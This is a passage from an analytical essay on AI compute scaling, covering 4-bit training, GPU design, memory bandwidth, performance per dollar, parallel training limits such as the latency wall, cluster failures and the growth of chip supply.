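Training in this format moved quickly from experiment to use. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reported the first 4-bit training of a model with billions of parameters on trillions of tokens, with accuracy comparable to 8-bit training. Nvidia has since trained larger models this way. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters trained on a corpus of 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. The larger model uses only 55 billion of its parameters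 for each token, so its training took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To measure how much accuracy the larger model lost to 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia copied it at three points in training, switched the copies to 16-bit arithmetic and trained them on another 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's prediction error was less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. Training became unstable late in the run, but switching to 16 bits did not fix this, so the 4-bit arithmetic probably did not cause it.

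Nvidia kept the last 15% of the model's layers, and several other parts, at higher precision than 4 bits. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tested whether this is necessary. An 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4 bits trained normally for about 300 billion tokens before its error began to climb. With the last 15% of layers in 16 bits, it completed a trillion tokens with an error less than 1.2% above that of full 16-bit training. A 30-billion-parameter model finished within 0.81%. The ranking of the training methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so a short test can favour the wrong one.

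Keeping some layers at 16 bits costs speed. Suppose that 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic and that the last 15% of layers do 15% of the work. The run then takes

0.85 ÷ 4 + 0.15 ≈ 0.36

of the original time, which makes it 2.8 times as fast instead of four times.

Making up for the lost accuracy takes more compute. Under the scaling law that Asterisk used, in which ten times the training compute lowers the error by 11%, offsetting a 0.4% higher error takes about 8% more compute, and offsetting a 1.2% higher error takes about 27% more. 4-bit training is still worthwhile with that extra compute, but a format that lost a few per cent more accuracy would not be.

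Researchers disagree about whether the penalty from low precision shrinks as models grow. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* that part of it never goes away. Their example is a parameter whose best value is 0.25 in a network that can use only whole numbers. Training adjusts an unrounded copy of the parameter. While the copy rounds to 0, each correction pushes it up, and once it rounds to 1, the next correction pushes it back down, so the parameter keeps switching between 0 and 1 however long training continues.

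Kim and colleagues fitted a scaling law that includes such permanent errors, using models of up to 0.9 billion parameters. It predicts that the best precision rises with the compute budget, so the largest training runs would gain least from very low precision. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), however, finds that low precision need not set a floor on the error in a simplified model that rounds up or down at random, in proportions that make the average correct. Nvidia's results are also encouraging, since the penalty was smaller for the 550-billion-parameter model than for smaller models in the same family.

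Even if accuracy held, precision could be halved only twice more, from four bits to one. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, concludes that most of the easy gains are gone and that there is little or no room to shrink further.

### Matrix units

Before a processor can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers involved. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a GPU, again at 45 nm. That is 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. On an ordinary processor, which rearranges its instructions to run them faster, an instruction to add two numbers can use 250 picojoules, of which the addition itself uses about 0.03.

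Nvidia's matrix units, the Tensor Cores, multiply two small grids of numbers with a single instruction. Each instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 picojoules for overhead. If a multiplication and addition together still take 1.5 picojoules, their total energy, including overhead, falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 1.9.

Designers cannot repeat a saving of that size, because removing all the remaining overhead would cut the energy of the matrix instruction only from 140 picojoules to 110, about a fifth.

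Chipmakers can still make matrix units larger. In Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of GPUs, each matrix unit processes twice as much data per clock cycle as in the previous generation, Blackwell. For example, Nvidia says that a multiplication that takes four steps on Blackwell takes two on Rubin. But a unit that does twice as many multiplications at once needs roughly twice as much multiplication circuitry, so making units larger this way requires more transistors.

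### Sparsity

Many parameters of a trained network are close to zero and barely affect its output. A developer can set two out of every four to zero, and a GPU built for this pattern skips them, which doubles its peak speed. The pattern has to be regular because searching for scattered zeros would take extra time and circuitry. This helps only if the model still works well with half of those parameters removed.

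Rubin applies the same pattern to numbers that the model computes while it runs. In attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, the GPU first computes a full set of scores. It then keeps two of every four, so the later steps process half as many.

Keeping only one number in four would double the peak speed again. But each such step discards more information, so sparsity has the same kind of limit as shorter numbers. Dally still considers it one of the most promising directions. Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law* that Dally also expects further gains from simpler numbers and better memory circuits.

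### Several dies in one package

A lithography machine can print an area of at most about 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, which limits the size of a die, a single piece of silicon. Nvidia's largest dies already reach that limit, so its Blackwell and Rubin designs join two dies in one package, with a link fast enough for programs to treat them as a single GPU.

Rubin has 336 billion transistors, about four times the 80 billion on the H100's single die. Adding a second die roughly doubled the count, and denser transistors roughly doubled it again.

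Manufacturers can also add a third or fourth die, but the buyer has to pay for and power each one. A second die is like a second GPU, except that data move much faster between dies than between separate GPUs.

### The memory wall

All these changes speed up arithmetic, which helps only if data arrive in time. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the arithmetic speed of GPUs doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth about 5-fold. The point at which slow memory leaves the processor waiting for data is called the memory wall.

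Whether memory bandwidth limits a task's speed depends on how many operations the task performs on each byte it reads. The H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so it needs about 300 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. When a model writes text for one user, the GPU reads each two-byte parameter to do one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, so the GPU runs at about 1/300 of its peak speed.

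If the GPU serves 300 users together, it can read each parameter once and use it 300 times. This works less well for long conversations, because the GPU also has to read each user's stored context separately.

Moving data farther also takes more energy. Dally gives 640 picojoules for reading a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip and 5 picojoules for reading it from a small memory beside the arithmetic units. Multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7 picojoules.

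HBM addresses both problems because thousands of short wires connect it to the processor. Memory bandwidth has recently grown much faster than the older trend. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 8 for Blackwell's B200, and NVIDIA lists 22 for Rubin. Bandwidth thus grew 6.6-fold in four years, doubling about every year and a half.

According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, memory bandwidth grows two to three times per GPU generation, but latency, the delay before the first data arrive, does not improve. HBM with more bandwidth therefore helps a GPU that can request a lot of data at once, but does little when each small step has to wait for the one before it.

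### The latest chips compared

The table shows peak speeds in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. A dash marks a missing figure. The B200's 16-bit speed is a quarter of its 4-bit speed.

| Chip | Transistors (billion) | 16-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 80 | 1,000 | – | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 208 | 2,250 | 9,000 | 8 | up to 1,200 |
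| Google TPU v7 (2025) | – | 2,300 | – | 7.4 | – |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 336 | – | 25,000–50,000 | 22 | – |

Nvidia advertises Rubin at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. Sparsity can at most double the speed, so the figure without it must be at least 25,000 trillion.

At equal precision, the B200 is 2.25 times as fast as the H100 but has 2.6 times as many transistors, so its speed per transistor is slightly lower. Comparing the B200's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed would make the gain look twice as large. Memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, slightly more than 16-bit computing speed, so the memory wall did not get worse at that precision.

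Google's newest chip in the table is within 10% of Nvidia's B200 in both speed and bandwidth, which somewhat supports Dettmers's view that hardware designers are converging on the same solutions. Google's chips have also moved closer to the memory wall since TPU v2 was announced in 2017. From TPU v2 to TPU v7, 16-bit speed rose 50-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 12-fold.

Peak speed is a poor guide to how much useful work a new chip does. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates how many requests from AI agents all the chips sold so far could serve. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Li's index assumes requests with about 262,000 tokens of stored context and 1,000 new ones. Memory and the links between chips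 therefore matter as much as arithmetic. By this index, a GB300 (the improved Blackwell) does eight times as much work as an H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory), and a Rubin GPU does about 2.2 times as much as a GB300.

Nvidia's own figures are much higher. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin systems running agents process up to 30 times as much per megawatt as GB300 systems. Nvidia's description of the chip gives a figure of up to ten times as much work per unit of energy as Blackwell. Both figures measure work per unit of energy, not per GPU, and "up to" refers to the most favourable conditions. Rubin has less than three times the bandwidth of Blackwell, so a 30-fold gain is plausible only where the older system was running far below its limits.

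Li's index has the opposite weakness, since it is calculated from specifications and does not account for software. In a check with the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the calculated throughput.

### Performance per dollar since 2018

Dettmers's claim that GPUs offered their best value around 2018 can now be tested in more detail. The estimate of 49% growth a year (90% range: 36% to 66%) comes from Epoch AI's records of chips sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It depends on three choices about what to count.

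Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, so a chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long gains nothing. Halving the length can still raise the result if speed more than doubles. For example, Nvidia's threefold gain in peak speed from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers would count as a 50% improvement.

Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Without the adjustment for inflation, growth was 45% a year, so inflation explains little of the result.

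Product mix matters more, because each quarter's figure is an average over the chips that companies bought, weighted by spending. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. The average also mixes different kinds of price. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's at a sale price that includes a large profit. This partly explains why Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times as much per dollar as a GB300.

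Comparing Nvidia's chips with one another avoids most of these problems. At Epoch AI's prices, a GB300 offers about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the 2020 A100, an improvement of roughly 30% a year over five years. This agrees with Epoch AI's longer-term estimate of a doubling every two and a half years, which suggests that the 49% reflects an unusually fast change of generations. By either figure, performance per dollar kept rising long after 2018.

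A narrower version of Dettmers's claim is better supported, namely that without matrix units and shorter numbers, a dollar would have bought less computing each year. Epoch AI reports that operations per second rose by only about 20% a year before counting the gains from those two features. Meanwhile, the launch price of Nvidia's leading AI chip rose by about 35% a year, from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the designers, who could have used the transistors in the matrix units for ordinary arithmetic if customers had wanted it.

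### Energy per operation

An H100 performs 1.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second for each watt, or about 0.7 picojoules per operation, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At 40% a year, efficiency doubles every two years. Epoch AI's newer overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29% a year. The lower rate better fits the overview's example, in which the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released four years earlier, a gain of 32% a year.

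In 2021, a commenter on Veedrac's original essay gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. A tenfold gain in seven years requires efficiency to grow 39% a year.

In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac used an AI model to check the forecast and got a gain of about 2.9 times so far for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, with about eight times likely by 2028. That extrapolation looks high, since a gain of 2.9 times in four years becomes only about 6.4 times in seven at the same rate. Comparing 8-bit operations in 2021 with 4-bit operations now could double the gain so far to nearly six times. The forecast's success may therefore depend on whether a 4-bit operation counts as a full one.

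Designers can still save energy by specialising further. Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip for running models, is rated at 700 watts, compared with 1,200 and 1,400 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt as Nvidia's system on three open models. The ratio fell to about 1.5 when Nvidia's system used a technique that predicts several tokens at once. Part of Jalapeño's advantage comes from a newer generation of HBM, which Nvidia's Rubin also has. Nvidia's GB300 still did 20 to 25% more work per chip than Jalapeño.

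Running chips more slowly at a lower voltage saves much more energy. A small test chip that Dally described reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt at 0.46 volts, while the H100 reaches about 3 trillion 8-bit operations. The test chip's clock speed ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz and falls with the voltage. A company that ran its GPUs this way would need several times as much silicon for the same overall speed, which makes sense only where electricity is scarcer than chips.

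The energy efficiency of AI chips and their performance per dollar have so far improved at about the same rate. Epoch AI finds that the power the chips draw per dollar spent on them has therefore stayed roughly constant. A developer that doubles its spending on chips still needs about twice as much power.

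## What happens when more GPUs train one model

Doubling the number of GPUs does not quite double the speed of a training run, because the GPUs have to exchange results at every step, and this exchange does not speed up in proportion to the size of the cluster.

Suppose a training step on 1,000 GPUs takes 8.5 seconds, of which 8 seconds is work that can be divided evenly among more GPUs and 0.5 seconds is communication that takes equally long on a cluster of any size. On 16,000 GPUs, the divided work takes 0.5 seconds and the communication still takes 0.5, so the step takes 1 second. Training is 8.5 times as fast with 16 times as many GPUs. On 160,000 GPUs, the step takes 0.55 seconds, so the last tenfold increase in GPUs makes training only about 1.8 times as fast.

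In practice, communication time varies with the size of the cluster, and GPUs can do some of the communication while they calculate. How much communication slows training depends on how the developer divides the work.

### Four ways to divide a training run

In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. The replicas then add up their gradients, the lists of corrections to the parameters, which keeps the copies identical. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that to do this, each replica has to receive about two numbers per parameter, almost regardless of how many replicas there are.

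For a model with 400 billion parameters, that makes 800 billion numbers, or 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. If 1,000 GPUs share one replica, each receives 1.6 gigabytes. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) lists a network speed of 400 gigabytes per second for a server with eight H100s, or 50 gigabytes per second per GPU. At that speed the transfer takes about 0.03 seconds, and it happens only once per step.

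Tensor parallelism divides individual layers among GPUs. Each GPU holds part of a layer's grid of parameters, so it can calculate only part of each sum. The GPUs have to add their partial sums together before the next operation can start, and they do this in every layer, on the way forward through the model and again on the way back. Developers usually keep this traffic inside a server, where the links between H100s run at 900 gigabytes per second.

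In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers. Each group passes its intermediate results to the next, which takes little bandwidth, but the later groups have nothing to do until the first results arrive. Developers therefore cut the batch into small pieces that follow one another through the pipeline. The share of time that GPUs spend idle is then

idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces)

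With 8 stages, GPUs are idle 47% of the time when there are 8 pieces and 11% when there are 56. A newer schedule can eliminate this idle time by postponing calculations that no other stage is waiting for, but it needs about twice the memory.

Expert parallelism suits models that contain several alternative versions of a layer, called experts, and use only some of them for each token. Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter model broadly works this way. Different GPUs hold different experts, and each token's intermediate results go to whichever expert is selected for it. Little data moves, but its destinations change from token to token, and the other GPUs may have to wait for one that holds a heavily used expert.

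Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that there are only four ways to divide the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. A developer can split one multiplication by examples or by parameters, and can assign separate multiplications to different GPUs by layer or by expert. Combining these methods usually works better than using one of them as much as possible. In a simplified model without experts, the most efficient way to use 16 times as many GPUs is to double the number of replicas, double the number of pipeline stages and split each layer into four times as many pieces.

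### Larger batches and where they stop helping

A developer can also reduce the share of time GPUs spend communicating by giving each one more to do between exchanges. In the opening example, the 16,000 GPUs could process a batch 16 times as large. Each step would take 8.5 seconds again, so the GPUs would go through the training data 16 times as fast.

Whether the model also learns 16 times as fast depends on how noisy the gradient is. A gradient calculated from a few examples is a rough estimate of the best correction. Averaging over more examples improves the estimate and allows a bigger correction, until the estimate is so good that further examples hardly change it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a 2018 formula for this effect:

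improvement per step = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the gradient varies from one example to another. Doubling the batch makes each step 83% more effective when the batch is a tenth of the noise scale, but only 5% more effective when it is ten times the noise scale. The critical batch size is the size beyond which larger batches bring sharply lower returns.

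In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly on two language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They took saved copies from different points in training, continued each one for 2 billion tokens with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that kept the error within 0.01 of the error at the other sizes. The critical size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models were similar.

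This suggests starting with a small batch and enlarging it as training proceeds. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model this way. It needed 43% fewer steps than with a small batch throughout and ended with a slightly lower error. Using the large batch from the beginning took 75% fewer steps than the small batch, and the final training error was only 0.002 higher, so exceeding the critical size for part of a run seems to do little harm.

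For very large runs, the important thing is whether the critical size keeps rising as models train on more data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that other researchers had fitted a year earlier:

critical batch size ≈ 22.9 × (training tokens)^0.47

Ten times as many tokens would allow a batch about three times as large, so the number of steps would still rise 3.4-fold. For a run of 600 billion tokens, about as long as Merrill and colleagues' runs, the formula gives a batch of 8 million tokens, about half the plateau they found. The results are compatible because the formula gives one batch size for a whole run, while the plateau applies late in training.

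### Measured losses on up to 2,048 GPUs

Fernandez and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how efficiency falls as a cluster grows. In one test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model and gave each H100 two examples per step, so the batch grew with the cluster. Between 128 and 2,048 GPUs, the speed per GPU fell by 37%, so sixteen times as many GPUs did only about ten times as much work. Power per GPU fell only from 658 to 620 watts, so the work done per unit of energy fell by a third.

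Part of this loss came from how the researchers stored the parameters. To save memory, they spread a single copy over all the GPUs, which then had to collect each layer's parameters from one another before using them. This takes longer with more GPUs. When the researchers also divided each layer between a few GPUs, the 2,048-GPU cluster became 53% faster. If the two results are comparable, this change recovers nearly all of the loss, and the cluster does about 15 times the work of the smaller one.

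They had less success with a batch fixed at 32 examples. Even with the best division of the work they could find, utilisation fell from 40% on 16 GPUs to less than 15% on 256, so sixteen times as many GPUs were less than six times as fast. But such a batch has only about 131,000 tokens, less than 1% of the critical size that Merrill and colleagues measured. A developer training a large model would not spread so little work over so many GPUs.

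The first test is more realistic, but it could not have continued much further. With two examples of 4,096 tokens on each of 2,048 GPUs, the batch was already 17 million tokens, which is where the critical batch size levelled off in Merrill and colleagues' models. A larger cluster training the same model would have to split a fixed batch among more GPUs, as in the second test.

Faster chips make the problem worse. The best utilisation for the same model was 60% on the older A100 and 41% on the H100. The H100 does arithmetic three times as fast, but the links between GPUs in a server are only 50% faster, so more of the communication delays the calculations. Even so, the H100's useful speed was about 2.2 times that of the A100.

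### The latency wall

A model's layers have to run in order, and so do its training steps. Each operation in this sequence takes some minimum time, however many GPUs share it. This limits how large a training run can be if it must finish in a given time, a limit Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the latency wall.

Their simplified model consists of L blocks with two matrix multiplications each. A step goes through all the blocks forward and then backward, which makes 4L operations in sequence. If each operation takes at least t seconds and each batch contains b tokens, a run lasting T seconds can process at most

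tokens = b × T ÷ (4 × L × t)

If a model has 100 blocks, trains on batches of 4 million tokens and needs at least 9 microseconds per operation, each training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. About half of the 9 microseconds is for starting a multiplication on the GPU, and half is for the network. At most about 2.2 billion such steps fit into three months, enough to process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.

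According to the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind fitted in 2022, a model uses its training compute best with about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest possible model would therefore have 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training compute would be

6 × 4.3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

Once a run reaches this size, extra GPUs cannot speed it up at all.

Efficiency starts to fall much earlier, because of bandwidth. A GPU's share of a multiplication is like a cube whose sides are the number of inputs, outputs and examples. Halving all three sides cuts the arithmetic to an eighth, but the data the GPU has to move only to a quarter. When the shares get small enough, GPUs spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

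Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100 servers and searched for the fastest way to divide each run among the GPUs. At about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. Larger runs are still possible, but in a typical case beyond this point, ten times as many GPUs would train a model only about five times as fast.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's language model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is 1/40 of the lower threshold and 1/40,000 of the upper one. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach the lower threshold in a little over two years and the upper one in between six and seven. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so larger runs may already have taken place.

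Epoch AI concluded in a report on the limits to scaling that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, which is ten times the lower threshold but a hundredth of the upper one. It also estimated that the latency wall lies between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. Erdil worked at Epoch AI, so the report is not an independent check.

### What could move the thresholds

The table shows where efficient scaling would end in the simulations if one assumption changed.

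| Assumption | Efficient scaling ends at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 servers with eight GPUs each | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Links as fast as those inside a server across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both hardware improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Present hardware, but critical batch size grows faster | 3 × 10³³ |

The batch size matters most. In the main scenario, ten times the training compute raises the critical batch size by a factor of 1.5. The last row of the table instead uses a relation published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which gives a factor of 2.1. The formula with the exponent 0.47 gives 1.7 if the number of tokens grows with the square root of training compute. All these figures are extrapolated from runs far smaller than those in the table.

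The wall rises with the square of the batch size. Using Merrill and colleagues' 17 million tokens instead of the assumed 4 million would raise it about 18-fold, to roughly 4 × 10³² FLOP. Depth has an equally strong effect, as halving the number of blocks could allow a training run four times as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used a single set of published models to infer how depth grows, and they found little research on whether wide, shallow models work as well as deeper ones.

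Other assumptions are probably too generous. Many developers train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. At 40 tokens per parameter, the limit would fall by half. The simulations also leave out GPU failures.

Nvidia's newer 72-GPU racks should raise the lower threshold, but their GPUs also calculate faster and therefore need more data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate this threshold only to within one or two orders of magnitude. Money may run out first. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

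### Failures in large clusters

In the usual form of training, every GPU has to work for any of them to make progress. If one fails, the whole job stops and restarts from the most recent saved copy of the model. Adding GPUs makes this happen more often.

*Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in training, reports that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The run still went well, averaging about 40% of the cluster's peak speed with interruptions included, based on Epoch AI's figures of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 72 days.

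*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's later and larger clusters. A job on about 32,000 GPUs still spent 95 to 97% of its time training. Hardware caused 78% of its interruptions, and the most common cause was the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

The same way of working became too inefficient at 100,000 GPUs. Meta's engineers estimated that a failure would occur every 18 minutes and that each restart would take up to 10 minutes. Setting up the connections between GPUs alone took about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds with 16,000. That could leave as little as 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. The true share would be lower because this calculation excludes the time GPUs spend repeating steps after each restart.

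The 44% figure depends heavily on the failure rate. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, the same rate would interrupt a 100,000-GPU job about every 50 minutes, and 10-minute restarts would then leave 80% of the time for training. Either the larger cluster was less reliable per GPU or the estimate of 18 minutes between interruptions was cautious.

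*MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for GPUs, gives an estimate in between. It covers only the links between servers and the network. If each link lasted five years on average, one out of 100,000 links would fail within half an hour.

Salpekar and colleagues limited the effect of a failure by dividing the cluster into replicas, usually 10 to 20, of several thousand GPUs each. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others keep training. The repaired replica copies the current parameters from a healthy one while the healthy replicas train the next step. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero, after which all the replicas are identical again.

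In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the time lost per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. The engineers could run only one such test. They checked its effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm, so the evidence on quality at full scale is indirect.

The share of time a cluster spends training is different from its utilisation, which is the share of peak speed it reaches while training. A cluster that trains 80% of the time at 40% utilisation delivers 32% of its peak speed overall. If it trained only 44% of the time, it would deliver 18%. A developer who multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed without allowing for failures will overestimate the training compute of a very large run.

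Some faults do not stop the job. A GPU can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, and Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by wrong numbers to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped to enormous values. Finding a faulty server could take days. Network congestion can also slow a job without stopping it, and *MCCL* cites measurements in which these slowdowns averaged 72 minutes.

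### Training across buildings and sites

A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often does not fit in one building. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a network joining several neighbouring buildings, which Meta built for its Llama 4 models. A message between two racks in the same zone of a building takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, a message between zones 15 times as long, and a message between buildings 30 times as long.

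Forms of parallel training differ in how often GPUs must exchange data. Replicas of the model exchange gradients once per step, which takes about 20 seconds in Meta's large runs, while GPUs that share a layer exchange results many times in each step. Meta therefore keeps each replica within a single building and sends only gradients between buildings.

The same arrangement can work over longer distances. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. Meta's method passes gradients around a ring of replicas, which takes 30 successive transfers for 16 replicas. If each transfer crossed 1,000 kilometres, one round would add about 0.15 seconds of delay. Even several rounds would be a small part of a 20-second step, but near the latency wall, where a step takes milliseconds, the delay would be much longer than the step itself.

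Training one model across distant data centres also requires high bandwidth between them. Epoch AI estimated that connections of 4 to 20 petabits per second, in line with existing trends, would support training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. It concluded that developers would have more trouble finding enough electricity than enough bandwidth.

Developers already train some models across multiple clusters, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. They will probably do so more often, because they cannot keep lengthening their runs. Better methods and chips appear during a long run, so beyond a certain length, developers do better to start later and train for less time. Epoch AI estimates that this limit is about nine months and expects the largest models to reach it around 2027.

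### Work that divides more easily

Most of these difficulties arise because all the GPUs help update the same parameters. They largely disappear when a company runs many copies of a finished model. Each copy answers its own users and doesn't need to exchange data with the others, so twice as many copies can serve about twice as many users. If one copy fails, the rest keep working. The copies can also be in different countries and run on different kinds of chips.

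When each copy of a large model occupies several servers, communication between them still affects how fast the copy answers, but does not limit how many copies a company can run. Si and colleagues used better communication software to cut text generation time by 15 to 80% for one version of Llama 4.

Separate training runs are just as easy to divide among GPUs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete that many in a month. A company running twenty experiments at once on such a site would manage twenty moderate-sized clusters instead of one enormous one. The experiments would avoid the latency wall, and a failed GPU would interrupt only one of them.

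Reinforcement learning lies between the two. The model's attempts at each task are independent, so thousands of copies can produce them at the same time, even at different sites. A program or another model then scores the attempts, and only the parameter update needs closely connected GPUs. Every copy must then receive the new parameters. For a model with 400 billion 16-bit parameters, that is 800 gigabytes, which a server with a 400-gigabyte-per-second connection could receive in 2 seconds.

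But reinforcement learning has its own delay, because a model writes each attempt one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes, and running more copies of the model cannot shorten it. A thousand updates that each wait for new attempts would take about 12 days. Developers can save time by starting the next attempts before an update is complete, but the model then learns from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

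## How fast the supply of AI computing can grow

Developers can add GPUs only as fast as the industry can make, house and power them. In late 2026 the supply of AI computing was still growing quickly, but the amount used in the largest training runs was growing faster.

### Sales, sites and training runs

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

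Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In 2023, after ChatGPT came out, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI's older estimate that total capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 includes that surge. Growth may still be slowing, though Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant. Sales may also have paused between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation, by July 2026.

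The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Several larger sites are under way. The table uses estimates that Epoch AI published in June 2026.

| Site | Main user | Million H100-equivalents | Expected date |
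|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | 2.0 | October 2027 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | – | 3.5 | November 2027 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 | January 2028 |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI | 2.0 | January 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1.7 | March 2028 |

The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, faster than the nine months that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for earlier machines. Planned sites imply a slower pace, with the record doubling about every eleven months as it grows from 1.5 million in November 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028.

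### Spending and better chips

Growth in computing sold is growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance. With price-performance rising 1.49 times a year, spending has to grow

2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.7 times a year

If chips stopped improving, spending would have to grow 2.5 times a year to keep computing growing at the same rate. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about 44% of the growth in computing, and higher spending accounts for the other 56%.

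The sales data cover 2024 into 2026, while the price-performance data cover a slightly earlier period, 2023 to 2025. The uncertainty in the price-performance figure alone means the necessary growth in spending could be anywhere from 1.5 to 1.8 times.

Actual spending is consistent with this calculation. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion spent on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars, a rise of 63%. Total capital spending by the largest cloud companies, a broader measure, has grown about 70% a year.

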